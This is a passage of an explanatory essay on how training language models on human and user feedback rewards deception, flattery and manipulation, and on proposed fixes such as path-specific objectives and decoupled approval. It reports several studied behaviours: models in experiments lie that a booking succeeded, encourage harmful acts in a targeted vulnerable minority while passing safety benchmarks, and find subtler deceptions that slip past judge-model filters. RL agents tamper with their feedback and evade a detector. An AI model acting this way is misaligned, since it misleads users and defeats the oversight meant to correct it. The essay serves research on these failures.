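If the first reply scores one point more than the second, for example, the predicted chance that a rater chooses it is about 73%. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The raters' choices show which reply they preferred but not why, so a reply chosen because it sounds confident gets the same credit as one chosen because it is right.

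*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the reward model's score, the rating a hurried person would give, and the verdict of experts with unlimited time. Training raises the reward model's score. If a reply scores well because of a quirk in the reward model, people can still see that the reply is bad. But the reward model may have picked up a weakness from the raters, in which case people who check the reply will make the same mistake.

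Users leave feedback too, usually as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, this feedback appeals to companies because it is free, satisfied users use the product more, and the model can adapt to each person. Each rating applies to a single reply, so there is no pair to compare. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can train on such ratings by making replies with positive feedback more likely and those with negative feedback less likely.

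A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can exploit a weakness only if doing so raises its average rating across all raters. It often has a lot of information about a user, whose messages may reveal their mood, politics and worries. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because they reveal some of the same information.

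An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that people give a thumbs-up at these rates:

| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Most people | 80% | 10% |
| Easily flattered people | 30% | 90% |

Suppose 2% of people are easily flattered. A model that cannot tell who they are gets a thumbs-up 79% of the time if it is honest with everyone and about 12% of the time if it flatters everyone. Flattering everyone would get more approval than honesty only if more than 54% of people were easily flattered. A model that can recognise the 2% gets the most approval by flattering them and being honest with everyone else, which earns a thumbs-up 80.2% of the time. This is the best policy however small the group is, although a smaller group gives training fewer examples to learn from.

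### Raters who approved wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They trained it with two reward models. A task-specific one imitated people's careful judgements of such arguments, and a general one imitated preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare replies from two models. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward when a program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated how the human evaluators checked programs, since they wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

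The evaluators were 35 freelancers, who had three minutes per question, and ten students, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Training | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
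| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. When defending wrong answers to the questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

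Training made the model's mistakes harder to spot. Wen and colleagues describe this as a weakening of people's ability to evaluate, but the evaluators had not changed. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and nobody saw the same question twice.

Researchers now dispute whether ordinary RLHF would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to 482. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model answered almost every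 question with the same letter, A or B.

They then supplied the full stories, replaced the base model with a newer one and had it reason step by step. In this version, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have made some difference. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, about a third of the prompts were also cut off, though they say they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect there.

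In the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original team replies that training software commonly truncates text and that real raters do not have time to check long sources. They stand by their claim but now call their system a "model organism", an artificial example built to study a fault. A commenter objected that the 2024 paper had presented the set-up as natural.

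The reply is reasonable about raters, since few people can read a 5,000-token story carefully in three minutes. But the evaluators could look up a quotation in the story, which the reward model could not do. The reply also gives no good reason for showing the answering model only a tenth of the text. The human study is still evidence that people accept more wrong answers from models trained this way, but it does not show that a competent developer would train such a model by accident.

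### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams and colleagues studied feedback from users, whom they simulated with language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and went through KTO on the results. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped improving. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts, divided among four environments:

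| Environment | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encourage it, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it | Claim that the booking succeeded, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
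| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, which makes the user more likely to try it |
| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Feedback gaming means obtaining positive feedback by harmful means such as deception, flattery or manipulation. It appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. The training method only sampled replies at random and reinforced the ones users liked, without searching for clever strategies, so small differences between mostly harmless replies were enough to start the gaming.

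The model mostly exploited reactions that the simulated users already had. In therapy talk and political questions, each conversation had one reply and one rating, so training could not reward the model for changing what a user would want a month later. In booking assistance, the lie gave the user a false belief about one booking, and it earned a thumbs-up because the user gave the rating before they could discover the truth.

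Action advice came closer to changing the person. The model's reply influenced whether the user did the harmful thing. Users who did it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, but Williams and colleagues had built that good experience into the simulation and call the set-up unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, since in theory influence should earn more reward over longer horizons. Harm did not increase significantly, but the training was too unstable for this to be evidence against the theory.

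### Targeting a small minority

Because not every user would reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of simulated users. The backgrounds of "gameable" users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the simulation had them reward it for encouraging harmful plans. The other users seemed independent and rewarded appropriate advice.

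Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving properly with the rest. In one demonstration, the same model gave harmful encouragement to one user and suitable advice to another, although the two prompts were almost identical apart from the user's character. The targeting did not depend on the word "gullible", because it also occurred when the backgrounds differed in other ways. As the invented example with flattery suggests, once a model can recognise a group, that group's share of the population hardly affects which treatment wins the most approval from it.

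Harmful behaviour also increased significantly in models from Google's Gemma-2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters, although Williams and colleagues had spent less effort tuning their training.

Standard safety tests mostly missed the change. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. Scores often stayed about the same even when every user had been gameable during training. With 2% gameable users in therapy talk, the trained model's scores matched the original's. They compare the learned behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only in response to a particular cue, which the benchmark questions did not contain. Attackers normally plant backdoors, but this behaviour came from ordinary feedback training.

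Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. This reasoning almost never led it to avoid the harmful reply. The model usually justified the reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said, and it was often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. It had not written out its reasoning during training, so the feedback had never rewarded these justifications directly. The researchers do not treat them as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

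### Safety data and judge models

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to mix examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the safety benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model safer than it was.

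The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this judge. One was told in general terms to look for harm, and another was given a list of principles. A third rated harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. A fourth kept harmful conversations in the training data as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best, and harmful behaviour remained.

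In booking assistance, filtering changed how the model deceived users. The judge recognised false claims that a booking had succeeded, and the model stopped making them. It learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge was less likely to object to this, and presumably users would be too. Travellers discover a false claim when they find that they have no ticket, but they may never learn that the tool failed if it has persuaded them to stay at home.

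In booking assistance and action advice, the judge used as a filter missed much of the subtler harm. In therapy talk and political questions, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned from the remaining borderline cases to produce harmful replies consistently. Adding a judge also gives the model a second reaction to satisfy, and training will keep a harmful reply that gets past both the user and the judge.

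Developers can use the same kind of judge to check for harm after training. This works for overt cases if they check replies to the training prompts, which contain the cues. Outside researchers do not normally have those prompts.

### How much simulated users can establish

No real person took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly deploying such models to collect ratings would be expensive and could be unethical. They argue that the simulation doesn't need to represent most users, because a small minority who reward harmful replies would be enough.

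That is a fair defence of the claim that training will exploit such feedback where it exists, but it doesn't establish how often vulnerable people press thumbs-up on harmful advice, or whether their messages contain cues as clear as those in the simulation. A real minority might also be less consistent than simulated users who all follow similar instructions. Williams and colleagues cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people. The later critique, which Micah Carroll co-wrote after co-leading the work on simulated users, has weakened that support.

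*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on conversations with biased users would also make a model dishonest elsewhere. The researchers simulated conversations between an AI therapist and users who were either benign or biased, meaning that they welcomed unhealthy advice. The users rated their satisfaction, and the researchers then trained two versions of the therapist model on its own conversations. They trained one to imitate the 10,000 best-rated conversations and the other with KTO on the 10,000 best and the 10,000 worst. They tested both on DeceptionBench, which measures how often a model's answer contradicts the belief shown in its reasoning. Before this training, the model's deception rate was 26.94%.

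| Share of biased users | Deception rate after imitation | Deception rate after KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.93% | 27.93% |
| 10% | 30.51% | 31.10% |
| 20% | 28.84% | 30.18% |
| 50% | 33.52% | 31.52% |
| 100% | 36.52% | 32.17% |

The increase at 10%, which Hu and colleagues emphasise, is only about three points, and both rates are lower at 20%. Their other experiments suggest that the test is noisy. The same base model had a deception rate of only 21.11% after training on ordinary data mixed with 5% bad medical advice, training that should not have made it more honest. The increase with a fully biased population after imitation is more convincing. Because the test had nothing to do with therapy, this increase suggests that a habit learned by pleasing one kind of user can spread to other situations, though it does not show that any user changed.

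*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied models that compete for an audience. El and Zou instructed two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write truthful sales pitches, election messages and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news stories. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between two messages, and each model was trained on the winners. A second training method, text feedback, also taught the model to predict what the audience thought of each message.

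The paper's abstract reports, for instance, that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The underlying rates, as judged by GPT-4o, are less dramatic:

| Harmful content, as a share of messages | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | With text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
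| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in elections and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media. Across all five measures, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. In the other two, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell although the posts became more popular.

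The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs, the first from Llama trained on winners and the second from Llama with text feedback. In the run that produced the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose only from 2.28% to 2.41%. More deception also did not always bring more success. Qwen's misrepresentation increased by more than half when it trained on winners, yet its pitches beat the untrained model's only 50.08% of the time.

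El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had preferred them 55.9% of the time, so it predicted the human choices well in this case. But participants only said which description made them more likely to buy, so the result does not show that misrepresentation persuaded them. The simulated audience's personalities did not change, so the models could succeed only by appealing to existing tastes.

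### Hearts on real conversations

Meta has tested this kind of training on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a chatbot to receive "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users can attach to its messages. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in the rate of hearts.

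They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

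In absolute terms, the largest increase was from about 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million prompts. The smaller increase is barely statistically significant, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one user may send many.

The farewells are a clear example of a model gaming a reaction. People often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts began to end conversations unnecessarily, and sometimes said goodbye several times in a row when users typed something unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because a good conversation leads to both a farewell and a heart, but adding a farewell does not make the conversation good.

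The tone changed most, becoming more cheerful and enthusiastic. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised proper refusals because users rarely reward them. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to correct for this. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply is already very helpful, so that a charming tone cannot make up for a poor answer.

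These users were real, but the experiment does not show that the chatbot changed them. The reward model learned from hearts that people had given to earlier chatbots, and the new versions produced more of what people already liked. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with staying: users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Earning more hearts may not make people stay, though, since people who like a chatbot are probably more likely both to give hearts and to return. For future work, Han and colleagues propose training on retention or trust, which would reward longer-lasting effects on people, including any change in their habits.

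### The GPT-4o update

The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025 involved both training on user feedback and a decision based on it. OpenAI says it added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data, and that each change looked beneficial when tested separately. Its early assessment is that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings, so the size of their contribution is unknown.

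OpenAI's pre-launch checks failed for a related reason. The company gave a small number of users the new model and looked at measures including their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results were favourable, as one would expect of a model trained on the same kind of reaction. None of the checks specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because users seemed to like it, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when the user figures look good.

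OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would penalise replies that users soon regret. But Carroll and colleagues' theorem about horizons implies that measuring satisfaction over a longer period can also strengthen a model's incentive to change what satisfies people. For example, a user who has become dependent on reassurance might report high satisfaction for months.

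OpenAI's account does not show whether the update changed any users. The model was available for only a few days, and the company reported no measurements of users before and after the update.

### What flattering answers do to people

Experiments can measure such changes directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues compared responses from 11 leading models with advice people had given on similar questions. The models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model.

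Participants who received sycophantic answers became less inclined to act for others' benefit, but they rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This is better evidence of an effect on people than any of the training experiments, because it covers what participants intended to do in their own lives as well as how they rated a reply.

It still does not show that the change in people caused the higher ratings. Participants might have liked being told they were right and, separately, become less willing to make amends. The greater trust is more suggestive, because people who trust a model may rate its later answers more generously. Researchers could test this by giving one group a flattering model and another a plain one for several weeks, then having both groups rate the same new answers. If the flattered group rated plain answers lower than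 the other group did, the flattery would have changed their standards.

Cheng and colleagues infer that their participants' preferences give developers an incentive to train sycophantic models and give users an incentive to rely on them, but they did not train a model on the participants' ratings. The GPT-4o update makes the inference about developers plausible.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic's researchers looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use. They examined conversations with the company's Claude models for signs that the assistant might disempower users in ways they would regret. A relatively small share of conversations raised this concern. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher thumbs-up rate than average, for every type of disempowerment studied.

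The correlation has several possible explanations. The assistant might have won approval by taking over a decision. But people who want someone else to decide may be more grateful for an answer, or more likely to leave feedback. The study did not follow up with the users to see whether they became less independent or regretted the conversation.

### Whether users simply prefer such answers

*Who's in Charge?* itself suggests, more charitably, that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". People often hand decisions to doctors, lawyers and friends without being manipulated. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a difficult message may care more about saving time than about getting practice. Someone who asks for encouragement before a job interview may know that the praise is exaggerated. On this view, training the model to be less agreeable replaces the user's preferences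 with the developer's.

This reply is persuasive where people understand what they are getting. It does not cover the false booking, because the simulated user wanted a ticket and approved only because it believed there was one. It also does not cover the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues, who earned more for judging correctly and had no reason to want wrong answers. It is hard to argue that users wanted Meta's repeated farewells, even though the hearts increased.

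Advice about personal conflicts is a more difficult case. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues may sincerely have preferred to hear that they were right, and some of them may have been right. But people might enjoy agreement and still object if they knew that it made them less willing to repair a friendship. The other person in the conflict also has a stake in the answer but does not rate it.

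A thumbs-up does not show whether the user will later be glad to have deferred to the assistant or regret it. Replacing users' ratings with those of a model trained on better principles does not remove the problem. The Anthropic researchers used artificial prompts to test a preference model, a program that scores replies. It had been explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to disempower the user. Training an assistant on its scores would therefore not reliably discourage such replies.

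## Removing the incentive to act through the person

A useful agent will affect people, but its training need not reward it for doing so. Several proposed designs leave the agent free to affect people but give it no credit for any score it gains by changing them.

The assistant that divides its effort between service and influence shows the aim. Its score was $\sqrt{x}+k\sqrt{1-x}$, and at $k=2$ it spent only a fifth of its effort on service. Suppose the developer replaces the second term with $b$, the amount that influence would have added if customers had talked to a plain script instead. The score becomes

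$$U'=\sqrt{x}+b.$$

Since $b$ does not depend on $x$, the assistant now does best by putting all its effort into service, however good it is at influence. Separating the two terms is hard in practice because a real rating is a single number.

### Scoring an action as if the person had not changed

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate state" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate steering. People's political beliefs are delicate because a designer may have no right to rank them, and a system with an incentive to instil the "right" ones could do great harm. Other things are delicate for legal or practical reasons. Deliberately moving a market price may count as market manipulation, and a penalty for altering the scoring mechanism is useless if the altered mechanism no longer applies it.

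Their remedy is to train the agent on a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through the delicate state. The calculation has four steps:

1. The designer divides the state of the world into a robust part $S$, which the agent may use as it likes, and a delicate part $Z$. For a news recommender, $S$ might include who visits the site, and $Z$ the visitors' interests.
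2. The designer picks a default action $\bar a$ and assumes some policy $\pi$ for the agent's later actions.
3. The designer estimates $Z_{\bar a}$, the way the delicate state would have developed after the default action.
4. Training scores each candidate action $a$ by the reward that would follow if the robust state responded to $a$ while the delicate state followed $Z_{\bar a}$.

Up to a constant, the objective is therefore

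$$U_{\text{path}}(a)=U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}.$$

In the causal diagram, this removes every arrow into the delicate state $Z$ from the agent's action or from the robust state. No directed path then runs from the action through $Z$ to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over $Z$. The arrows out of $Z$ remain, and the agent still observes people as they are before each decision. A recommender can therefore respond to a reader's real interests without being rewarded for changing them.

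There are three ways to choose the substitute for $Z$. Suppose a reader clicks 20% of the cycling articles she sees today. A big race starts soon, and news of it would raise her click rate to 30% by next week. A default recommender that picked articles at random would raise the rate to 32%, and the trained recommender's plan to show her a long run of cycling articles would raise it to 60%.

| Method | Interest used to score next week's clicks | Value here |
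|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | What the agent's own actions lead to | 60% |
| Policy baseline | What a trusted default policy would lead to | 32% |
| State baseline | What a rule about natural change predicts | 30% |
| Fixed state | Today's interest | 20% |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it needs a simulation good enough to predict how the default would have affected people. A state baseline needs only a rule for how interests usually develop. Fixing the state is the simplest method and suits things that change little. In this example, it would make the recommender ignore the race and offer too little cycling. Whichever method the designer chooses, the substitute must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under evaluation, or the incentive returns.

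### An ice-cream cone and a news feed

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the objective on a toy problem. An agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching an ice-cream cone before it melts, and 1 for reaching it afterwards. The long route is too slow to get there in time. The short route is fast enough, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself, and then take the short route.

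An ordinary agent takes the short way, pushes the person into the river and scores 10. A path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and scores each plan as if the person stayed on the path. The short way then counts as blocked whatever the agent does, so it takes the long way and scores 1. If a fuller score subtracted 11 for pushing someone into the river, the ordinary agent's plan would score −1 and the path-specific agent's would still score 1. The method is meant for harms that nobody knows how to score, so a designer who could write that penalty would not need it.

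The agent still responds to the person's real position. In another version, it takes a random action a tenth of the time, so it sometimes barges by accident. Once the person is in the river, it takes the short way. Its average reward rises to 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for the accidents. Farquhar and colleagues count this response as an advantage because an agent that refused the short way after an accident would score even lower.

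The experimenters then returned to the simulated news service where context swapping had failed. They treated users' interests as delicate but their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may fairly win loyal users by serving them well. They changed the score that population-based training used to select recommenders, so that it no longer rewarded a recommender for making its users' interests more predictable. They compared a fixed state, a state baseline in which each user's favourite topic grew slightly at every step, and a policy baseline that recommended at random.

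All three slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. None meaningfully reduced accuracy or added more than 15% to training time, and loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended. Interests still drifted because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. Even a recommender that chose entirely at random caused some drift, and an accurate one causes more because it keeps showing people the same favourite topics. The path-specific objective could remove only the part of the drift that came from selecting recommenders for causing it.

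### When the substituted world never happens

Experimenters can calculate how simulated users would have developed under the default, but they often can't do this for real people, even with unlimited experiments. Suppose a good article today brings a reader back tomorrow. Her visit is part of the robust state, so the recommender should get credit for the clicks it brings. But the visit also exposes her to more articles, and the recommender should get no credit for how those change her interests. To separate the two effects, the designer would need to observe a reader who came back but whose interests developed as if she had stayed away. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, which implies that experiments cannot identify such effects once they extend beyond a single step.

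Farquhar and colleagues reply that the effects can be calculated under extra assumptions, which designers can justify in a simulator, and that milder assumptions can sometimes bound them. They add that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, provided the estimate does not depend on the agent's action. The designer also has to start with a causal graph and decide which things count as separate variables. The Alignment Forum post *incentives from a causal perspective* reports that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model. If the model includes a person's beliefs, the designer must also find a way to observe them.

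In *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman dispute the claim that a poor estimate is harmless. They examine a recommender design from *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), by Carey, Langlois and colleagues. The recommender chooses posts by predicting what a user would have clicked with their original opinions. Armstrong and Gorman apply the same idea to a mobile game whose operator wants players to buy expensive weapons. The system picks each new player's first opponent. A longsword and a flaming mace are equally good, but the mace costs more, and a player who loses to someone with a mace comes to overrate it.

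To remove the incentive, the designer has the system predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons. But a player who loses to a mace also learns how people fight with one, and the designer has not replaced that knowledge with its original value:

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Equal | Longsword |
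| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | Mace |
| Mace | Mace | Equal (substituted) | Never observed |

Two rules fit all the games the system has seen. Either players buy the weapon they rank highest, choosing the cheaper one in a tie, or they buy the weapon they have learned to use. Under the first rule, the system predicts a longsword in the last row and gains nothing from the mace. Under the second, it predicts a mace and keeps matching new players against opponents who carry one, as it did before the change. Players' knowledge of weapons can stand in for their ranking because the two have mutual information, meaning each helps predict the other.

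More data might include a few players who have mace skills and an unchanged ranking, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then treat every player according to this one artist's behaviour.

Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the criticised paper, agreed in the comments that an agent with no control incentive over something may still influence it as a side effect, especially where there is mutual information. He said the concept was meant to capture an agent's instrumental goals, and that his group had renamed it "instrumental control incentive" to make this clear. Armstrong answered that the problem was worse than side effects, because the agent could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the player. The new name describes the incentive in the designer's diagram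 more accurately, but the mace example supports Armstrong, because the learned predictor still leads the system to the manipulative choice.

Another commenter suggested substituting the player's original knowledge as well as the original ranking. This would work in the example, and the designer could do the same for every other variable that carries the influence. But each substitution also removes ways the system could raise purchases, and the commenter pointed out that a designer who went far enough might as well choose opponents with a random number generator. The same commenter doubted that a recommender could know a user's original opinions, since clicks come from many users at different times, which makes it hard to separate "before" from "after". Carey and colleagues had suggested learning from users who each saw only one post, which would keep the two separate but discard most of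 the data.

### Harm without an incentive

Even with perfect estimates, an agent can harm people without gaining from it. *Agent Incentives* (2021) notes that its definition of an instrumental control incentive leaves out such side effects.

In an example from the comments on Armstrong and Gorman's post, a site suggests five posts in turn, and a reader leaves as soon as one fails to interest her. She clicks a post about cats half the time. She clicks a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but reading it makes her so keen on pandas that she clicks every later panda post. Five cat posts bring an expected 0.97 clicks and five panda posts bring 2, so an ordinary agent shows pandas. An agent using the method calculates every click from her original opinion, which makes the panda posts worth only 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats.

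If she instead clicked the first panda post 60% of the time, five panda posts would be worth 1.38 clicks with her original opinion substituted, more than the cat posts. The agent would then show pandas for their immediate appeal, and her opinion would change just as much as if the agent had an incentive to change it. If the posts were about a political conspiracy, the agent's lack of incentive to convert her would not make her any better off.

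For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed the right way in the right places but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. Software that makes people type out a command before deleting their files similarly prevents accidents but does nothing to stop an intruder.

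Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influence from many directions. The small shifts in the week-long field experiment on X give this some support, but feeds run for years and may push many people the same way. Proving stability would require ruling out harm from all the ordinary behaviour an agent might learn, since a single bad example can disprove it. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is an empirical question and a matter of degree, and that several earlier methods assumed it without saying so.

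Deciding what is delicate is also an ethical choice. In the news simulation, the recommender is free to build loyalty in any way that doesn't work through users' interests, and the objective treats loyalty from habit or dependence the same as loyalty from good service. Treating too much as delicate can deny credit for good influence. If a music teacher's employer treated pupils' standards as delicate, the teacher would get no credit for pupils who learned to hear their own mistakes.

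### Asking about an action the agent did not take

A developer can avoid some of this modelling by changing which action people judge. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of an assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and might learn to make them easier to satisfy. In the paper's method, a supervisor rates how desirable an action is, taking its later consequences into account. The agent then maximises the approval of each action separately, without planning for future ratings.

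When a supervisor rates an action the agent has carried out, the action can influence its own rating. Decoupled approval removes the incentive to exploit this by having the agent draw two actions independently from its policy. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and training uses the rating only to make the rated action more or less likely.

Suppose a user would rate an assistant's help at 1 and its flattery at 0, but flattery also puts the user in a good mood, which adds 5 to their next rating. If the user rates the action they have just experienced, helping gets 1 and flattery gets 5. Now suppose the assistant flatters half the time and asks the user to rate an action chosen independently of the one it took. The user is in a good mood half the time whichever action they rate, so on average helping gets $1+2.5=3.5$ and flattery gets $0+2.5=2.5$. Because the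 mood raises both averages equally, training favours helping.

In general, let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's true approval of action $k$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the amount that the action actually taken adds to the rating. A standard training method, the policy gradient, multiplies the rating by $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$, which shows how to adjust the policy $\pi$ to make $k$ more likely. Because $c$ and $k$ are independent,

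$$\mathbb E[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)]=\mathbb E[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)]+\mathbb E[c]\;\mathbb E[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)].$$

The last factor is always zero, so on average the agent learns as if nothing had distorted the ratings. This works even if the supervisor does not notice the distortion.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks. In the main task, small apples earn 1 and a large apple behind a locked door earns 10. The experimenters counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

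| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

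The best decoupled agent disturbed the blocks no more often than an agent trained on the true rewards, which had nothing to gain by moving them but still did so in 6% of episodes. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from rewarding each action individually. Agents trained on approval of their own actions tampered only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, and decoupling removed much of this remaining tampering. Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from the size of these effects, since other tasks may offer more opportunities to tamper along the way. The detector worked well on an agent trained without it, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and escaped detection in 46% of episodes.

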